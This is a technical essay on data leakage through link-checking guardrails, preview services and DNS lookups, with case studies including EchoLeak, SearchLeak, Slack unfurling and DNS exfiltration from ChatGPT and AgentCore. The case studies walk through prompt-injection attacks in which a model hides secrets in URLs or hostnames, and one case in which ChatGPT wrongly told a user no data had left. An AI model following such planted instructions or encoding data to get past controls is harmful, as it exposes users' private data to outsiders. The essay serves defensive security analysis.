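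Link checks can contact sites even when they are set not to block anything. By default, Guardrails AI's check responds to a failure with "noop", short for "no operation", which at most records the failure. The request to the link still goes out. Another option, "reask", has the application ask the model for a new answer, which may contain a new link to check. NeuralTrust advises customers to start every detector in Observe mode, which reports problems without blocking messages. This keeps false alarms from blocking messages, but the URL analyzer still fetches pages because it bases its scores on their text. A company that tries out the analyzer on live traffic is therefore sending requests to the sites its users and agents mention.

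The order of checks can matter too. LLM Guard has another scanner, Sensitive, that looks for personal data in the model's answers. According to Protect AI's *API*, which covers running LLM Guard as a separate service, the scanners run in the order the operator lists them, and by default the rest still run after an answer fails one. So even if Sensitive comes first and recognises the home address, URLReachability presumably still sends the request. This is an inference from the two settings, because Protect AI does not describe the combination. An operator could avoid the request by listing Sensitive first and setting the service to stop at the first failure, but only for data that Sensitive recognises.

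Two of the products have documented checks that can reject a link without contacting it. NeuralTrust's gateway version rejects blocked domains before fetching anything, and WSO2's guardrail rejects links with disallowed protocols.

### Where the guardrails may connect

NeuralTrust documents the most protection. Its current analyzer accepts only HTTPS links and refuses internal and private addresses, as well as cloud metadata addresses, where cloud machines get their settings and sometimes their passwords. These restrictions defend against server-side request forgery aimed at machines behind the customer's firewall, but they still allow links to an attacker's server on the public internet if it uses HTTPS.

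The domain lists are therefore the only documented control that could stop the analyzer from contacting such a server, and both are empty by default. An empty list of allowed domains allows all domains, both in the sample configuration in NeuralTrust's *URL Analyzer* and in the current version. A customer who follows the company's advice to approve a few domains is much better protected than one who keeps the defaults.

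In the gateway version, however, an allowlist makes the analyzer skip links to domains that are not on the list, so it does not inspect those pages. If the agent can still open them, the allowlist closes one route for leaks but leaves the agent exposed to instructions planted in the pages. The current version reports such links as blocked, and the customer's policy can then stop the message. Stopping the message is safer, but users then cannot ask about any page that nobody approved in advance.

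NeuralTrust's *Content security detectors*, which covers an earlier version of the analyzer, gives a maximum of 10 links fetched per request. The current version has no maximum, although it fetches repeated copies of a link only once. Removing the cap improves inspection, since somebody could previously have escaped the check by placing a harmful link eleventh. It also removes a limit on leaks, which mattered if the model could choose only from a fixed list of addresses. With a list of 1,024, ten fetches could leak at most 100 bits. The cap gave little protection if the model could write addresses freely.

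The other three products have fewer documented controls. Protect AI describes settings for accepted status codes and the timeout, and Guardrails AI describes a setting for how to handle failures. WSO2 adds a choice between a HEAD request and a lookup. None of the three documents a list of allowed domains or a block on private addresses. Their code may still include some protection, and a company can also restrict the machine that runs the guardrail.

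It is unclear how any of the four handles redirects. Protect AI's sample configuration counts two redirect codes as success, which would make sense if the scanner stopped at the first reply, but the company does not say whether the scanner follows the redirect. NeuralTrust does not say whether its analyzer checks the new domain against the customer's lists after a redirect. Operators who rely on those lists would need to test this or ask the company.

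### How widely companies use these checks

LLM Guard has probably reached the most developers. Protect AI's *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy* reports over 2.5 million downloads and advertises URL reachability as a feature. But automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and the figure covers the whole toolkit of 35 scanners. In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, Ben writes that most teams use only a few scanners, typically those for personal data, passwords, prompt injection and sometimes abusive language. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product and has an interest in making migration look easy, but the claim is plausible because each additional scanner slows down every answer. If it is right, only a small share of LLM Guard's users run the link check.

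People who try the toolkit before installing it may run the check without choosing it. The code for Protect AI's online demonstration, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, selects every output scanner by default, including URLReachability. If a visitor pastes in a model's answer and doesn't change the selection, the demonstration would test the links in that answer.

Protect AI added the URLReachability scanner in version 0.3.7. Protect AI's *Changelog* dates that version to January 2023, evidently a slip for January 2024, since the previous version came out in December 2023. The last release, in May 2025, did not change the scanner. According to Ben, the project's code became read-only on 9 July 2026. The package still installs, so existing applications can keep using the scanner, but an official update that adds a domain list or blocks private addresses is unlikely. Other developers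 maintain a version called LLM Guard Rails, which is also on PyPI, the Python package index, and still includes the scanner.

In the review *LLM Guard*, last updated in October 2026, Cankurt recommends that new users choose a maintained product such as NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI. Moving to Guardrails AI would not by itself remove the risk for a team that still wants to check links, because the link check there works in much the same way.

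LLM Guard's URLReachability scanner sends each address in the model's response to whatever site the address names. Cankurt includes it in a list of output scanners, but also writes that LLM Guard does all its processing locally and that no data from prompts or responses leaves the user's infrastructure. That is true of many of the scanners, and it is a common reason to prefer such a toolkit to a cloud service. For example, Protect AI's *Malicious URLs Scanner* describes a check that uses a small model to score the address itself. OpenAI's guardrail for links likewise checks the address itself, using text patterns and a list of allowed addresses, and it blocks every link until the developer adds to that list.

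## Trusted servers that fetch links for others

The makers' documentation shows that some guardrails contact links, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen data through these guardrails. Researchers have got private data out through other servers that fetch addresses on request: a preview service in Microsoft Teams, Bing's image search and the preview systems of messaging apps. Each time, an AI model followed planted instructions and supplied the address, and a server that the company trusted delivered it to an outsider.

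### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. One user entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote its notes over the records.

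The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using. The code that saved the notes had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

Checking the file name did not solve the problem because the set of sensitive files kept changing and some people had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and give permission to use it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks in *On access control, capabilities,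 their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

A link-checking guardrail also has authority from two sources. Its operator gives it permission to send requests to the internet, and the model supplies the address. By Hardy's reasoning, the guardrail should contact an address that the model wrote only if the model could have contacted it directly. That would make the sixth premise false, since the guardrail could no longer reach places that the model cannot. But the check would then be useless for a chatbot with no web access, because the guardrail could not test any of its links.

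### Requests that go inward and outward

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is the best-known form of this problem on the web. MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that fetches a URL without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. MITRE classes it as a type of "unintended proxy or intermediary" and lists it as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning software.

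Most explanations of SSRF concern requests to internal systems. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a website that fetches images from addresses its visitors supply. The server can also reach the company's intranet, so a visitor can supply an intranet address and get back a page that only employees should see.

The 2019 theft of data from the bank Capital One began this way, through a security tool. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), an intruder tricked a misconfigured web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, into contacting the metadata service. That service gives machines in Amazon's cloud their credentials. The firewall had far more permissions than it needed, so the intruder could use its credentials to list and copy the bank's stored files. The cloud security company Wiz puts the loss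 at over 100 million credit applications.

When a link check leaks data, the data goes out in a request to a public server that anyone could contact. The outsider who runs the server can read the data from the request, so they don't need the reply.

| | Inward | Outward |
|---|---|---|
| Where the request goes | A private system | A public server that the outsider can watch |
| What the outsider wants | The reply, or an action on the private system | The data in the address |
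| What the trusted server contributes | Access to the internal network | Permission to send requests out |
| Effect of blocking private addresses | Stops many attacks | None |

The last row matters because blocking private addresses is the usual advice for software that has to accept any link. MITRE recommends an allowlist if the operator knows in advance which sites the software needs. For software that must connect to arbitrary domains, it suggests blocking a list of private addresses and internal names, which it rates as moderately effective but possibly "the strongest option available". A general link checker has to connect to arbitrary domains, so following this advice still leaves a way for data to get out, as in NeuralTrust's analyzer. Some SSRF guards also resolve each domain to see whether it leads to a private address, and that lookup is itself an outside contact.

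The outward form, in which the guardrail contacts a stranger's site, may not count as SSRF. MITRE's definition depends on an expected destination, and a guardrail built to test every link has none. "Confused deputy" fits better because it depends on whose authority the guardrail uses, not on the request's intended destination.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search a user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about an attack they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal data from Copilot just by sending the user an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public reports but did not reproduce it.

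The email contained planted instructions that looked like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about internal work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other documents and follow the instructions. It then put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee didn't have to click anything, because the chat window loaded images automatically.

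Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for planted instructions but missed them because of how the email was worded. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The third defence was a content security policy (CSP), a rule that a website gives the browser to limit which servers its pages may load from. This worked at first, and the browser refused to load an image from an unknown server.

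The researchers then examined the domains that the policy did allow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they focused on two other Microsoft products, SharePoint and Teams. Teams had a preview service that fetched addresses given to it. The researchers got Copilot to write an image link to this service that contained the outsider's address, with the stolen data in it. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and the preview service passed the request on to the outsider's address.

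Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. SC Media gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming outside content. They write that the patches also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the company in some contexts. They mention no change to the preview service.

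EchoLeak was a demonstration of data theft, and earlier demonstrations had worked on other products. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate it when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in production. EchoLeak differs in its last step, in which one of Microsoft's own services carried the data past a defence that had blocked the direct route.

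### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another Microsoft service that could do the same thing. Their paper *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The attack depended on three weaknesses.

Copilot's search page accepted a query as part of its web address and treated the query as instructions. An outsider could put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft page and send it to an employee. If the employee clicked it, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote an image link containing, for example, the title of an email. Email titles can be sensitive because some services put login codes in them.

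Microsoft had a sanitizer to make such output harmless by turning any page code in the answer into plain text, which the browser would display and not run. But the sanitizer ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it found the image link and sent the request, with the data in it, before the sanitizer ran.

The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search with an image by giving its address, and Bing's servers fetch the image to analyse it. The image link in Copilot's answer pointed to this feature and gave it an address on the outsider's server. Bing's servers then requested that address, which contained the email title.

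The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft mitigated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own systems and had no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, a medium rating, because the attack needed a click. Varonis argues that removing any one of the weaknesses would have stopped this attack, because it needed all of them. Neither account specifies which ones Microsoft removed. Bing has to fetch pictures to search by picture, so Microsoft could not have stopped those requests without losing the feature.

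### Why the content security policy did not help

In both cases the browser obeyed the policy. SearchLeak involved two requests, one from the employee's browser to Bing and another from Bing to the outsider's server. Copilot's policy applied only to the first, and Bing was on its list of allowed sites. The browser could not stop the second request because Bing made it.

The facts are a little less clear for EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral describe a Microsoft service fetching the address for the browser, but they also write that the outsider's log might show either Microsoft's IP address or the victim's. The rest of their account is consistent with the same explanation.

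A policy of this kind lists permitted servers but can't control what they do with a request. Allowing images from Bing also allowed requests to any other Bing service that would answer an image request, including a feature that contacts addresses supplied by strangers. Varonis therefore advises companies to review their lists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. This review is difficult because a large domain may host hundreds of services, and the people who write the policy may not run any of them. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only the company's own servers that the application needs, without wildcards that admit a whole domain, and sending any permitted fetches through a controlled internal proxy. In EchoLeak, however, the permitted server belonged to Microsoft, so ownership alone doesn't show that a server is safe to allow.

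The policies were still useful. Without them, a plain image link to the outsider's server would have been enough, and the researchers would not have needed Teams or Bing. But a content security policy can't restrict a guardrail that opens links, because the guardrail usually runs on a server and makes its own requests before any browser has received the answer.

### Link previews in messaging apps

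Many people talk to AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack, Telegram and Teams, which often fetch posted links to make previews. Slack calls this unfurling. The feature existed long before AI agents, and it was mostly harmless when people chose the links they posted.

Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explained in August 2024 how planted instructions could make an agent leak data through link previews. Willison (2024), who follows such attacks closely, had not thought of this one before.

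Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* says its servers "must fetch every URL in a message" to find out whether each link leads to pictures, video or audio, which Slack treats differently from pages of text. Slack therefore has to contact the site before it can decide whether to show anything, as does a guardrail that needs a site's reply before it can give a verdict. By default, Slack does this for messages from apps as well as from people.

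In February 2026 PromptArmor, the security company that later reported the flaw in Atlassian's Rovo, let the public test for this problem. People had their agents post a link to a test site, which recorded whether a preview request arrived and what data it carried. They could also report which agent and app they used. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram.

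Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, a summary of press coverage, says that the pairing that leaked most often was Microsoft Teams with agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them. Discord with OpenClaw and Slack with the coding assistant Cursor also leaked, while Claude in Slack and OpenClaw in WhatsApp appeared less vulnerable. These results show that the leak works on several widely used services. They don't show which pairing is riskiest, because the participants were self-selected and a popular product would get more reports than an obscure one.

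A case from 2025 is closer to the problem with guardrails. Anthropic had published a connector that let AI agents read and post messages in Slack. A cautious company could limit the agent to posting in one private channel and might then let it post without approval, since only colleagues would see the messages. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* showed that this was unsafe because the connector left link previews on. When the agent posted a link containing a message from another channel, Slack's servers sent that message to an outside website. Limiting the agent to one channel didn't prevent the leak, because the software that processed its output could reach the whole internet.

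A single link can also trigger several requests. Embrace The Red found that when the link led to an image, three different Slack programs requested it. This makes little difference to the leak, because the first request already delivers everything in the address.

### Who should turn previews off

Developers can stop Slack from fetching the links in any message their app posts by switching off both `unfurl_links`, which covers pages of text, and `unfurl_media`, which covers pictures, video and audio. Slack says it will not crawl the link if both are off. Switching off only one presumably isn't enough, because Slack would still have to fetch the link to learn which setting applied. Slack also advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages written by a language model.

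This leaves the decision to whoever builds the agent or the connector. Embrace The Red similarly argues that any AI connector that posts to a messaging app should have previews off by default, perhaps with an allowlist for domains that need them. The agent's maker is in a good position to do this because they know which messages a model wrote. The messaging service may know only that an app posted them, and many apps post links that didn't come from a model, such as those in news alerts.

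An opt-out is weak because every developer has to know about it and use it. Embrace The Red reported the flaw in the Slack connector to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the connector, so it would not receive a patch. It is unclear whether the report prompted this. The connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, and its users could protect themselves only by changing the code or replacing the connector. If Slack had turned off previews for messages from apps, all of those installations would have been safe without an update.

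Rankiteo says the fixes depend largely on the messaging platforms. PromptArmor wants both messaging services and agent makers to act. Services would offer preview settings, and agent makers would use them or pass the choice on to users. PromptArmor would also like services to let people turn previews off for a single chat or channel, so that companies could set aside safe channels for AI agents.

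OpenClaw's case suggests that the disagreement should be about defaults. OpenClaw already had a setting to disable Telegram previews, and PromptArmor confirmed that it stopped the leak. People were exposed because previews were on by default. Previews are a small convenience, so an agent's maker gives up little by turning them off by default. A messaging service could do the same for messages from apps and let developers of ordinary bots turn previews back on. The service's change would also cover agents whose makers have stopped maintaining them or are slow to respond. For example, PromptArmor found Rovo's flaw still unfixed more than two months after reporting it in May 2026.

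### How far the comparison with a guardrail holds

The table sets the cases beside a guardrail that opens links in a model's answers.

| Case | What fetches the address | Why it does so | What the user has to do | State of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Teams preview service | To make a preview | Ask Copilot a question | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Bing's image search | To analyse a picture | Click a link | Microsoft fixed it by June 2026 |
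| Messaging previews | The messaging service | To show a title and image | Use an exposed agent | Depends on settings |
| Link-checking guardrail | The guardrail | To decide whether the link is acceptable | Use the chatbot | No attack in these reports |

In each row, a server in a trusted position fetches an address that somebody else chooses. The cases also satisfy the first four premises, which are enough for a leak: a model shaped the address, the model put something secret in it, a server contacted it where an outsider could watch, and no person approved that contact. The Slack connector's case also satisfies the sixth premise, because Slack's servers could reach places that the agent could not.

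The outsider's server receives the same request whether a link is fetched by a guardrail as a safety check or by a product feature such as Teams previews, Bing's image search or Slack's unfurling. A safety check should at least treat the link with suspicion, but that affects only what happens after the server replies. Capital One's firewall was also a safety tool, and an intruder was still able to use it.

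The difference in purpose matters more for repairs. Slack can skip a preview and the message still arrives. A guardrail that stops contacting links can no longer check whether they work, so its operator has to give up that test or find another way to do it. Microsoft could also protect all of Copilot's customers at once by changing its own servers, while companies that run their own guardrails each have to change the settings.

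A guardrail would also take fewer steps to exploit than Copilot did. The Copilot attacks needed a chat window that loaded images and a permitted service that would pass on the request. A guardrail that tests every link fetches the link itself, so an ordinary text link is enough. But Copilot is the same product for all its customers, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on many, whereas link checks are optional and an outsider usually can't see whether a company has installed one.

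In SearchLeak, data also left before a safety measure had finished, but for a different reason. Microsoft's sanitizer was too slow to stop the browser's request, but it made no request of its own. Sanitizing the output at the moment of display, as Varonis recommends, would have stopped the browser, as would holding back the whole answer until the sanitizer had finished. Neither change would stop a guardrail that opens links from sending its own request.

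Advice meant to prevent attacks like EchoLeak can also create this problem. Reddy and Gujral recommend that companies remove links to unapproved domains from a model's answers, and expand and verify redirects before displaying a link. To find out where a link redirects, software normally has to contact the linked site. It contacts only approved sites if it removes unapproved links first and checks each new address against the same list before following it. But if it expands redirects first, it becomes another server that fetches any address the model writes.

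## What a DNS lookup alone gives away

A guardrail can leak data just by looking up a link's host name, because the lookup can carry that name to a name server that the domain's owner runs or rents. Suppose the planted complaint makes the parcel company's chatbot put another customer's details in a link's host name instead of its path. The guardrail's lookup then delivers those details to the stranger, even if the guardrail never sends a web request and then blocks the message.

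Like the Teams preview service in EchoLeak, the resolver is a service the company trusts, and it passes on whatever name it receives. Companies that block a machine's web traffic often still let it use a resolver, because a lot of ordinary software stops working without one. In 2026, researchers showed that this resolver access had undermined OpenAI and Amazon products for running AI-written code, one from each company.

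### Who receives the name

Several DNS privacy features hide a name from other people, but not from the domain's owner. *DNS Query Name Minimisation to Improve Privacy* (Bortzmeyer, Dolmans and Hoffman, 2021) traces a lookup of `a.b.example.org` by a resolver with an empty cache. With query name minimization, the root server receives only `org` and the `.org` server only `example.org`, but the name server for `example.org`, which would belong to the stranger in a deliberate leak, still receives the full name.

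Encrypting the query only stops eavesdroppers between the guardrail and the resolver. Wicinski points out that the resolver's operator can see as much as before, and the name server still has to receive the question. Wicinski also notes that people usually have some agreement with whoever runs their resolver, but they have no control over the name servers and may not know that anything can be observed there.

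Passive DNS services may spread the looked-up name further. They collect the answers that name servers give, and Wicinski writes that they can sometimes reconstruct the data for an entire domain. The well-known services leave out the IP address of whoever asked but keep the name.

A host name holds less than a path, but often enough. DNS allows at most 63 characters in each label and ignores the difference between upper and lower case. If the model can choose every character from the 26 letters and 10 digits, one label carries at most

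63 × log₂(36) ≈ 326 bits.

That is far more than the order number needs, and a 512-bit encryption key would fit in two labels.

### ChatGPT's code environment

ChatGPT can run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, in a closed environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said this environment could not make direct network requests to the outside. ChatGPT could send data to other companies' services through an approved route, which showed the user the destination and the data and asked for permission.

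Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) reports that ChatGPT's environment blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed DNS lookups, which the researchers used to send data from a conversation to their own server. ChatGPT gave no warning and did not ask for permission. Check Point Research attributes this to the model operating as if the environment were offline, so it did not treat the lookups as sending data to an outsider.

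The attack began with a malicious prompt. A user might paste one from a website that presented it as a productivity tip, or open a custom GPT that contains one. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions and files. To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded lab results and described symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the data anywhere.

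The demonstration also shows why a lookup's small capacity offers little protection. A model can read a long document and reduce it to a diagnosis or conclusion, which is both the most valuable part and the easiest to send.

OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the researchers published. Check Point Research does not describe what OpenAI changed, and it reports no use of the flaw outside its own tests.

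### AgentCore's Sandbox mode

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a similar tool called AgentCore Code Interpreter to companies that build their own agents. It runs code that a model has written, and the customer chooses how much network access the code gets. AWS advertised one setting, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the security company BeyondTrust describes running code in Sandbox mode that tried to contact an outside address. The attempt appeared to fail, but the DNS query had reached the company's server. AWS wanted a fuller demonstration, so BeyondTrust's researchers built one that used only DNS lookups to copy sample customer records and access keys out of a test account.

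What an attacker could have taken this way depended on what the customer let the interpreter read. The default permissions in AWS's starter toolkit covered all the files in the account's S3 storage and all its stored passwords and keys. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same gap. It observes that customers often give a sandboxed interpreter powerful permissions that they would never give one with internet access, because they trust the "sandbox" label.

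AWS took more than seven months to close the path.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap to AWS, which reproduces it three days later |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports the gap separately |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
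| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the path |

AWS said only that it had withdrawn the first fix because of "other factors". In March, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS considered the behaviour intended and not a vulnerability, although AWS had rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. AWS explained that DNS had to work because code in Sandbox mode must reach S3, which it finds by name.

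That explains why the interpreter needed to look up Amazon's names, but not why it could look up everyone else's. A later test suggests that AWS could separate the two. On 26 April Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tried each network setting in turn. In Sandbox mode, the names of four AWS services resolved, while `google.com` and `github.com` did not, and the code could connect only to S3. AWS had kept the function that it gave as its reason and still closed the leak. (Gebala writes that AWS had done this before Unit 42 published, but the test came later, and BeyondTrust's more detailed timeline gives 15 April.)

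AWS changed its descriptions of Sandbox mode along with the product. After the reports, it added that code in this mode can "perform DNS resolution". By May 2026, it described the mode as giving "limited external network access to AWS services". AWS also offers customers an automatic check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails any interpreter in Sandbox mode because the mode does not qualify as private.

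Only VPC mode passes. It runs the interpreter inside a private network that the customer controls. AWS recommended it to customers who needed complete isolation, and a security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine urged companies to move critical work there immediately. But when Gebala set up a private network with no route to the internet, `google.com` still resolved, because AWS's own resolver made the outside query. It stopped resolving once Gebala added DNS filtering, which BeyondTrust and AWS had also recommended. Gebala, who maintains a tool for auditing AWS accounts and sells advice on them, did not run a name server to collect data, so the test shows an open path but does not demonstrate a complete leak. Still, a company that moved to VPC mode in March without adding the filter would have had a more open DNS path by late April than one that stayed in Sandbox mode.

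### How far the incidents apply to link checks

Neither product is a guardrail, and some of the research doesn't apply to link checkers. Both teams also sent commands back into the closed environment through the answers to their lookups, which worked because code inside was reading the answers and carrying out the commands. A link checker normally uses the answer only to decide whether a name exists or where it leads, so a stranger could receive data through it but could not take control of it this way.

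A link checker is easier to exploit in one respect. In the ChatGPT and AgentCore incidents, an attacker had to get the model to write and run suitable code, but if a guardrail resolves every link, the model only has to write a link. The incidents also show that a failed connection isn't evidence that no data got out. In BeyondTrust's first test, the sandbox seemed to have worked until the researchers checked their own server.

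### Why a guard may have to look up names

The usual defence against server-side request forgery requires a DNS lookup, so it conflicts with the simplest response, which is to forbid link checkers to resolve names at all. A program that fetches links has to avoid private systems, but anyone who owns a domain can point it at a private address. The program has to look up the name to find out where it leads.

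GitLab's *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (2026), a security advisory dated 18 June, concerns a guard in PraisonAI, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. PraisonAI's tools use the guard before they fetch web pages. The guard recognised private addresses written as numbers but did not look up where names led, so a name that pointed to an internal system passed and the tool fetched from that system.

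The guard did not resolve names, despite a code comment to the contrary. PraisonAI's earlier fix only made it recognize more ways of writing a numeric address. Another part of the same package already resolved each name and checked every address returned. The advisory rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity, and version 1.6.59 fixes it.

The developer of a link checker therefore has reasons both for and against resolving names. A lookup adds little risk if the checker will fetch the link anyway, because fetching includes a lookup and sends the site the full address. But if the checker resolves a stranger's domain and then blocks the link because the domain isn't on the company's allowlist, the lookup has already sent out the name. Checking the allowlist first would block the same link without sending anything.

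A product can sometimes avoid this conflict by choosing when to resolve names. Cisco's *SSRF protection* describes two checks in DefenseClaw, the company's security software for AI agents. The first covers addresses that administrators enter for sending notifications. Where possible, DefenseClaw resolves these names when it reads the configuration, and because an administrator wrote them, the lookups reveal nothing about anybody's conversation. The second covers model requests that pass through DefenseClaw's proxy, for which Cisco documents only a block on private addresses written as numbers. This check needs no lookup, but by itself it would miss a name that leads to a private system, as PraisonAI's guard did.

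### Putting the checks in order

The published solution for names that a model supplies is to run every check on the text of the address before the first lookup, then resolve the name once and connect only to the result. Resolving the name only once defends against DNS rebinding, in which a domain's owner returns a harmless public address when the guard looks up the name and a private one when the program looks it up again to connect. If the program connects only to the addresses that the guard has checked, it has no need for a second lookup that the owner could answer differently.

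docs.rs' *ssrf.rs* is the source code of a guard that works in this order. It is part of agnt_tools, a library of tools for AI agents written in the programming language Rust, and it has five steps:

1. It rejects a few host names that belong to cloud metadata services.
2. If the developer has set an allowlist, it rejects any host that is not on it.
3. It looks up the name once.
4. It rejects the request if any of the addresses that come back is private or otherwise forbidden.
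5. It gives the remaining addresses to the program, which connects to those and no others.

The developers explain in a comment that the second step comes before the DNS lookup "so the agent never issues a lookup for a rejected host". Their earlier version checked the result of one lookup and then let the web library make another, which left it open to rebinding. Another guard on docs.rs also returns the addresses it has checked so the program can connect to exactly those.

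Waldrep states the principle more generally in *Your AI agent leaks API keys through DNS queries*: "Scan ordering is a security property." Waldrep wrote Pipelock, a proxy that scans AI agents' requests in this way, and has an interest in showing that other tools scan too late, but the argument does not depend on Pipelock. Many data-loss filters search the contents of web requests for secrets. A program normally resolves the host name before it sends its request, so a secret in the host name leaks through the DNS lookup before such a filter has anything to search.

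Pipelock first checks the protocol and compares the domain with its allowlist and blocklist. It then searches the address for known kinds of secret and for subdomains that look random. It resolves the name only after these checks, to see whether it leads to a private system. Waldrep places three more checks after the lookup, which limit the rate of requests, the length of the address and the total data sent to each destination. None of these seems to need the DNS answer, so by Waldrep's own principle they belong before the lookup. In the published order, Pipelock has already looked up the name by the time it refuses an address for its length.

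### What still gets through

The order of the checks prevents a leak only if an early check rejects the link. The table compares the arrangements for a link to a stranger's domain and a link whose hostname resolves to a private system.

| How the checker works | Does it look up the stranger's domain? | Does it stop a connection to the private system? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the text and never connects | No | Yes, as it makes no connections |
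| Fetches without checking where the name leads, as PraisonAI's tools did | Yes, when it fetches the link | No |
| Resolves the name and checks the result, then consults an allowlist | Yes, even if it then refuses the link | Yes |
| Consults an allowlist, then resolves once and checks the result | No | Yes |
| Uses the same order with no allowlist | Yes, unless another text check rejects the link | Yes |

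The last row describes agnt_tools when a developer sets no allowlist, which is the default. The second step then does nothing, and the guard looks up any domain that is not on its short list of metadata names, including a stranger's. The stranger's server has a public address, so it passes the later steps too. The guard still keeps the agent away from private systems, which is what its developers built it to do.

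agnt_tools requires the whole host name to match an allowlist entry, so the model can only choose among names that the developer has listed. If an allowlist also accepts any subdomain of an approved domain, the model can write part of the name itself. The lookup then normally goes to the approved domain's name servers, which is acceptable if the company trusts the operator of those servers with whatever the name might contain. OpenAI turns off subdomain matching in the sample settings for its link filter.

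A research assistant that cites pages from all over the web can't use a short allowlist, so its guard has to rely on recognising secrets in the text. This works best for secrets with a fixed format, such as the keys that programs use to log in to online services. A customer's home address or diagnosis has no such format. Waldrep acknowledges that Pipelock can miss a secret that the agent has rewritten or sends in small pieces over many requests. An agent that can reach a resolver without going through Pipelock avoids the checks.

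Running the text checks first is still worthwhile without an allowlist. It adds almost no work, since the guard was going to run those checks anyway, and it prevents the lookup for every link they reject. That leaves the many links that look harmless and lead to domains nobody has assessed. The guard has to accept the lookup for these links, refuse them, or find a way to judge them without contact.

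### Guardrails that only look up the domain

Some guardrails, such as WSO2's, offer a DNS lookup as a lighter alternative to a web request. WSO2 and Portkey both make gateway software that sits between applications and AI models. Portkey's *List of Guardrail Checks* includes a test for valid URLs in a model's answers, which has a similar setting called `onlyDNS`.

A DNS lookup reveals less than opening an ordinary link, because it leaves out the path and anything private in it, such as an order number or a document's secret key. DNS-only checks therefore somewhat help a company that worries mainly about accidental leaks like these.

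Looking up a link's domain name without opening the link protects much less against leaks when the model follows planted instructions, because whoever writes the instructions can have the model put the data in the domain name itself. The lookup is also unlikely to catch such a link, because the same person controls the server that determines whether the name resolves.

Following WSO2's advice to use its DNS mode in restricted networks could create a leak. An operator might choose that mode because the firewall blocks web requests but allows DNS, which is how ChatGPT's code environment and AgentCore's Sandbox mode were set up when they leaked. A chatbot that only writes text cannot look up anything itself, but a DNS-only guardrail would look up the domain in every link in every answer. That would make the sixth premise true, because the monitor could reach a place that the model could not.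 The stranger would receive the name only if the network's resolver resolves outside domains. Gebala's test in VPC mode shows that a resolver can do so even where no other traffic can leave.

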